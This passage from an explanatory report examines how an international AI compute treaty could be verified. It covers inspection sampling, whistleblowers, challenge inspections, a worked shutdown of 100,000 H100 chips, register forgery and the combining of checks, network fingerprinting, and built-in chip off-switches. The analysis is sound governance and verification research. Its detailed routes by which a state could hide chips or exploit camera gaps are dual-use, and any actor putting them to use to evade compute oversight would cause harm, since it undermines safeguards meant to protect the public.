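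Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training across much smaller sites, with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each. With connections of 100 megabits per second, training took about three times as much chip time as it would at a single site. If the same factor applied to the 20,000 chips, they would still reach the limit in a little over four days. The largest published run across separate sites was far smaller than many in the simulation, so the actual penalty could be higher or lower. In the simplest method, each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, which limits the model's size.

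The loss of efficiency alone would not stop a state. More sites also give inspectors more to find, although the number of possible hiding places grows too. Parshall counts the places in the United States that use enough electricity to mask a cluster under the one-fifth rule. The last column below shows the number of random visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site, calculated by applying the IAEA's sampling formula to his counts.

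| Chips per site | Sites needed for 20,000 chips | Places that could mask one | Visits needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | 1 | About 50 | 48 |
| 2,048 | 10 | Fewer than 1,000 | Up to 259 |
| 16 | 1,250 | About 235,000 | About 560 |

Splitting the chips as finely as possible multiplies the number of hiding places by several thousand but the number of visits by only about twelve. The calculation assumes that inspectors can enter every place on the list and always recognise the chips. It also leaves out sites with their own power supply that are missing from grid records.

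At the IAEA's 2025 rate of nearly 3,000 field checks a year, 560 visits would take about ten weeks. Random visits are therefore too slow to stop a run that lasts a few days, but they can deter a host that expects to pay for a violation afterwards. Parshall gives a standard formula for the point at which cheating stops being worthwhile:

chance of being caught = gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the host values the forbidden model as much as it fears the penalty, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter it, but if it values the model nine times as much, the chance has to be 90%. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from the model may therefore be very hard to deter.

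More sites also require more people. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions occurred about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a 35-hour run on 20,000 chips would have about 14 interruptions, some of which would need a technician on site. A small trusted team could do the repairs if the chips were in one building, but with many sites the host would need more technicians, as well as electricians and building staff who might notice the unusual equipment.

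### Whistleblowers and interviews

Each of those people could tell the verifier. If *n* people know about the hidden chips and each has an independent probability *q* of reporting them, the chance of at least one report is:

P(report) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 39% with 50 people and more than 99% with 500. In practice, the decisions are not independent. If the state punishes one informant severely, all the others become less likely to speak.

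Researchers disagree about how far a verifier can rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for international verification at every size down to 16 chips. Rahman rates them as highly effective against companies and other private groups but low against states, because a foreign programme can't easily reach people inside a state's secret project. Scher and colleagues assume that governments would sign an international agreement only when many people were worried about AI, including some people working on secret projects. Such worry seems plausible among civilian researchers, but less so in a closed military unit.

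In August 1995, after four years of intrusive inspections in Iraq, Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government then handed over boxes of documents it had withheld, which revealed a previously unknown crash effort to build a nuclear bomb.

To reduce that danger, the draft treaty requires states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, forbids retaliation, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop whistleblowers from reporting. It doesn't promise them money. Scher and colleagues think payments could encourage reports but might look like bribing citizens to betray their country. In the United States, financial regulators already pay informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a 2016 case in which three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch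 shared $83 million.

A state may prevent its employees from contacting the verifier. Regular face-to-face interviews would give them a chance to speak without arranging a secret meeting. The verifier would need to interview many people, including some with nothing to report, so that the state couldn't tell who had talked. Interviews can also reveal contradictions with the register. For example, a cooling engineer might remember installing equipment at an unlisted site, which inspectors could then investigate.

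### Purchases that need explaining

Inspectors can also look for purchases made to equip a hidden data centre. A host that has moved 20,000 chips out of the declared building does not need to buy more chips, but it may need transformers, chillers and network switches. Baker and colleagues point out that suppliers' documents for such specialised parts could help to reveal a hidden site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests comparing customs data with the needs of declared facilities and asking banks to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware.

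Rahman expects these methods to work well against private buyers in market economies, where a purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars is hard to disguise. But a state can buy through its armed forces or its own manufacturers, and it may already have a suitable building. An unexplained order for cooling equipment is therefore a useful lead, but finding no such order is weak evidence that there is no hidden site.

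### Challenge inspections

Satellite images, informants and purchase records can raise a suspicion, but somebody usually has to enter the building to confirm or dismiss it. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, whether or not the host has declared it. Under the draft treaty, a state can request one based on credible information. The host must then open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and both sides must approve the inspectors.

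A building can be emptied within a day. At the middle rate used earlier, 50 crews could remove 2,400 servers with 19,200 chips in 24 hours. The draft therefore allows officials to watch the site during the wait and to inspect people and vehicles that leave. The officials need to be in position before the host learns of the request. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers kept inspectors out of a military site near Fallujah while lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment drove away. The inspectors photographed the lorries, and the soldiers fired warning shots. Although the inspectors did not get inside in time, their photographs were strong evidence of a hidden programme.

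If the host has split its chips among several sites, one successful visit may expose the rest through shipping papers, network connections or staff. Rahman warns that some training methods allow a run to continue after losing a site, so inspectors should visit all the suspected sites at once. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year, which is enough to follow up good leads but far too few for the random searches in Parshall's calculations.

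Rahman cites as a precedent the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities under the New START treaty. Those inspections were mostly of bases that the two countries had declared, so they are a weaker precedent for entering a site whose existence the host denies. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, but no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

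The draft also makes an inspection easier to block than the Convention does. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. The draft requires every member of the Council to agree before an inspection can start, so the United States and China, which have the most AI chips to hide, could each veto a search of their own territory. Letting an inspection proceed unless most members object would remove these vetoes, but only if the Council had enough members to outvote the country under suspicion.

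## From the checks to a finding: a worked shutdown of 100,000 chips

The verifier has to turn its records, counts, seals and searches into a finding that other states can act on. The invented case below shows how, using the state that declared 100,000 H100s in one building. It follows the draft treaty's timetable, with days counted from the agreement's start. "Ruled out" means unlikely enough to set aside.

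| Day | Event | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | The host submits its register | Nothing | Every form of cheating |
| 121–150 | The verifier compares the register with suppliers' records | That all 20,000 chips missing from the register are hidden | 8,000 hidden chips, or secret purchases |
| 151–162 | Inspectors make the baseline count | A large shortage in the building | Later removal, or chips elsewhere |
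| 165 | The host cuts the power and inspectors seal the breakers | Large-scale computing in the building | Later removal, or chips elsewhere |
| 166–199 | Custody measures and random recounts continue | A long absence of many chips | A brief absence, or chips elsewhere |
| 200–202 | The cameras fail | Nothing new | Removal during the gap |
| 202–213 | Inspectors recount | That many chips are still missing | Chips used and returned during the gap, or chips elsewhere |
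| 215 | The verifier reports | | |

### From the register to the power cut

On day 120, the verifier has only the host's word. But the register commits the host to particular serial numbers, which will make it hard for the host to change its account later.

As in the earlier reconciliation, the suppliers' records show 20,000 chips that are missing from the register, and the host can account for all but the 8,000 it says it scrapped. Of the rest, 7,000 are at a server maker and 2,000 at a university. Inspectors visit both places on the same day so that nobody can move chips from one to the other and have them counted twice. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and uses simultaneous inspections to detect it.

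Resident inspectors start watching the exits on day 151, before anyone opens a server. They then check a random sample of 298 chips against the register, and the sample matches. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of revealing a shortage of 1,000 chips.

When the host cuts the power on day 165, the site's load falls from about 100 megawatts to 1 megawatt for lights, ventilation and security equipment. Inspectors list every machine still switched on. Their work so far does not show whether the chips were idle before day 165, so the finding can only start from that date.

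For the next five weeks, the seals stay intact and the cameras show nothing unusual. Inspectors recount a small sample on random days, once every two days on average, which would give them a 94% chance of catching a four-day absence of 20,000 chips.

### The two-day camera gap

On day 200, every camera in the halls stops working for 48 hours. The host blames a faulty power supply. Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, another state can demand an explanation. The host must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer it within five days. In five days, 20,000 chips could perform three times the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations, so the inspectors start a recount without waiting for the answer.

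The IAEA's safeguards glossary cautions that an anomaly in seals or cameras does not necessarily mean material has been removed, so inspectors have to check the material itself. At the rate used earlier, 50 crews could have removed 38,400 chips in 48 hours. The inspectors therefore immediately open 14 randomly chosen servers, which would very probably reveal a loss of 20,000 chips. They then check another 298 chips, and by day 213 all of them have matched the register.

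One rival explanation survives the recount. Somebody could have taken chips away, used them and returned them before the cameras recovered. The verifier can estimate how much work those chips could have done. Suppose the crews remove 800 chips an hour for *h* hours, drive them five hours to a hidden site, and later return them in the same order and at the same rate. After ten hours of driving, each chip has 38 − *h* hours left to work:

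total work = 800 × *h* × (38 − *h*) chip-hours

The total is largest when *h* is 19, with 15,200 chips working for 19 hours each. That makes about 289,000 chip-hours, or 41% of the roughly 700,000 needed to reach the training limit.

One gap is therefore too short to finish the model, but the host could save the partly trained model on a disk and continue during the next gap. Three such gaps would be enough, so the verifier should keep a running total of the work that gaps could have hidden. In this case, inspectors searched everything that left the site during the failure, and the electronic seals recorded no openings. The seals had their own batteries, so the fault that stopped the cameras should not have affected them.

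### Combining imperfect checks

Any of these checks can miss a diversion. As with the seal and camera earlier, independent chances of failure multiply:

P(all miss) = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃

Suppose 20,000 of the host's chips are at a secret site throughout the shutdown. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the baseline count has a 0.3 chance of missing this, the recount 0.2 and a national search 0.5:

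0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03

Three mediocre checks together have a 97% chance of exposing the diversion. But the calculation fails if one trick can defeat several of them.

The host might have struck the 20,000 chips off the register before submitting it. Inspectors draw both samples from the register, so they would never ask for a missing chip, however many they checked. Only the search could then expose the diversion, and the chance of missing it would be 0.5. If there is a 10% chance that the host has successfully forged the register in this way, the overall figure is:

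0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.077

The chance of missing the diversion is now more than twice the simple product. Better counting would help only a little, because even if both counts were perfect whenever the register was genuine, the risk of forgery would still leave a 5% chance of missing the diversion. The verifier would gain more from a check that doesn't rely on the host's list, such as delivery records that suppliers send directly to the verifier.

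Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" ways of verifying AI agreements: security features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. During a shutdown, the chips' security features don't work and a network tap has almost nothing to record. The sensors can still confirm that the building is dark, but only the three methods that rely on people or intelligence could reveal a secret site. A small, loyal staff would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, so the verifier shouldn't multiply those two methods' chances of failure as if they were independent.

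### Three possible findings

The verifier could make a claim about the building, the identified chips, or everything the host owns. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

| Finding | Evidence it needs | Wording that would overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| "This building is dark" | Meters on every power feed, a list of generators, and inspectors with access to every room | "The declared chips are off" |
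| "These identified chips have been off since day 165" | The first finding, plus a baseline count, identity checks, custody and recounts | "Inspectors verified all 100,000 chips" or "The host's chips are off" |
| "The host's chips are off" | The second finding, plus complete purchase records and a search for undeclared chips | "The host has no other chips" |

The IAEA also limits its conclusions to what it can check. Even when it looks for undeclared material across a whole state, it aims for "credible assurances" and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible.

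In the worked case, the evidence supports the first finding. It also supports the second, if the verifier discloses the camera gap and the use of sampling. It does not support the third while 8,000 chips are unaccounted for. The report on day 215 could say:

> From day 165 to day 215, inspectors found no sign of significant computing in the building. Their samples matched the register and had a 95% chance of revealing a shortage of 1,000 chips. The cameras failed for 48 hours from day 200. Other evidence makes it unlikely that anyone removed chips and returned them during that time, but does not exclude it. The host has not accounted for 8,000 other chips. The verifier therefore cannot conclude that all the host's chips are off.

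This wording states how large a shortage the samples could detect, but it does not give a probability that the host is honest. A trusting neighbour and a rival could accept the same inspection results and still disagree about that probability.

### False alarms

When diversions are rare, most alarms can be false even if the alarm seldom sounds for honest hosts. The IAEA generally keeps the chance of a false alarm very low in its statistical tests for missing material, for example at 1%. Suppose a chip alarm has the same 1% chance of sounding in an honest month and a 90% chance of sounding in a month with a diversion. If only one month in a thousand includes a diversion, 10,000 months would produce nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

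Making the alarm less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more diversions. A quick second check is usually better, because opening 14 servers takes little effort and an honest host should pass.

If the second check doesn't settle the matter, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly strong responses. The verifier first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious area more closely, then uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it can demand that the host switch its chips off during the investigation. That last step isn't possible here because the declared chips are already off, so a verifier that has tried the other steps has to choose between continued uncertainty and penalties.

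A host could exploit the verifier's patience by arranging several suspicious events that each have a plausible excuse. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, or penalties that apply only some of the time. Either kind would sometimes fall on an honest host whose camera broke, so the two sides should agree beforehand how many faults are normal.

### Deterring a host that wants to stay hidden

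A host that wants to cheat secretly has to get past every check every time, because a single detection exposes it. If it needed three camera gaps to finish its training run, and each gave inspectors an independent 50% chance of discovering the diversion, it would have a one-in-eight chance of going undetected.

By the deterrence formula used earlier, a 97% chance of detection is enough to deter the host unless it values the forbidden model more than 32 times as much as avoiding the penalty. If the possible forgery of the register reduces the chance of detection to 92.3%, that threshold falls to 12 times. But a host that has forged the register may know that the forgery worked. Only the search can then catch it, with a 50% chance, so the host expects to gain by cheating if it values the model more than avoiding the penalty.

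These figures are only a guide, because nobody can measure how a government weighs a powerful AI model against the risk of sanctions. The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", but it still expects better detection to deter more.

The penalty also has to be believable. Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can require more monitoring, make a violator give up hardware or call for sanctions, unless the United States or China vetoes the decision. But the draft lets any member state take "protective actions" as a last resort, on credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, and the Council reviews them for misuse. This makes the threat harder to veto, but a mistaken finding could start a war.

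None of this stops a host that no longer cares about being discovered. It could expel the inspectors, restore the power and reach the training limit in seven hours, which would leave other states little time to respond.

### Supervised use

If doubt remains, the parties can leave the chips off and keep investigating, or they can do something else with the chips, such as switching them back on for approved work under close monitoring. Chips that are running can prove their identity and answer timed location checks every day, so the verifier would depend less on seals and recounts.

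Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would record all network traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It works as follows:

1. The device converts the traffic into *hashes*, short codes that change if anyone alters the data.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data.
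3. The verifier later selects some of the hashes and asks the host for the matching data.
4. A secure facility checks whether the host's declared work explains that data, without showing it to the verifier.

The host doesn't have to trust the verifier's equipment, because passive splitters on the optical cables let the host see everything that equipment sends out. The design is meant for sites with 100,000 or more chips, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

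The device would stop the host from sending the results of hidden work out through the monitored cables, but it would not directly stop the work itself. Somebody could still carry the results out on a disk, so the site would need guards who also looked for storage devices. The proposal does not cover undeclared chips.

Scher and colleagues favour supervised use as an incentive to join, but warn that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if AI became much more capable before the agreement began. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the technical methods until substantial further research is done. In the worked case, the technical body ordered the shutdown because it couldn't monitor the running chips well enough, so supervised use would have to wait for better tools.

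### Built-in off-switches

A chip could also be designed to stop working without regular permission. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in a chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, which returns a signed licence for that number. The licence allows a limited number of operations, and the circuit blocks its part of the chip when they run out.

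The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so someone who unplugged a chip and took it to a secret site would need a new licence before using it. This works even if nobody knows where the chip is, because the chip stops by default and doesn't need an "off" signal.

To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip. He suggests using several designs, so that an attacker could not unlock them all by exploiting one flaw.

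With reliable off-switches, the verifier could worry less about a missing lorryload of chips and more about the signing keys. A thief could use the keys to issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends secure backups and a rule that several parties must approve each licence. He also warns that someone might add hidden flaws during design or manufacturing. He mainly aims to stop a well-funded private group, and treats resisting a state with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious goal.

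Baker and colleagues urge caution about any verification tool that can also enforce rules, because whoever controls it could abuse it. A government that accepts off-switches could give foreign rivals a way to disable its data centres. The circuits also have to be designed into the chip, so they would not help with the 100,000 H100s in the example or the 8,000 that are unaccounted for.

### Certified destruction

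Once inspectors have confirmed the chips' identity and watched their destruction, the chips no longer need to be guarded. Until then, custody matters as much as before, because the host could replace working chips with broken ones on the way to the shredder. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for specifying exactly what each side must destroy. As Scher and colleagues note, it listed by name the warships that its members had to scrap.

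Destroying the chips prevents the quick restart that powered-off chips allow, but it is irreversible and would cost this host about $3 billion at 2025 prices. The host could also replace the destroyed chips unless the verifier controlled new production. The draft therefore allows the Executive Council to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

Destruction also makes any hidden chips more valuable. If the host destroyed all 100,000 declared chips but secretly kept the 8,000, it could still reach the training limit in less than four days. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. To prevent a gap like this one, such a programme would have to start before the agreement, while owners still had the scrap to hand over.
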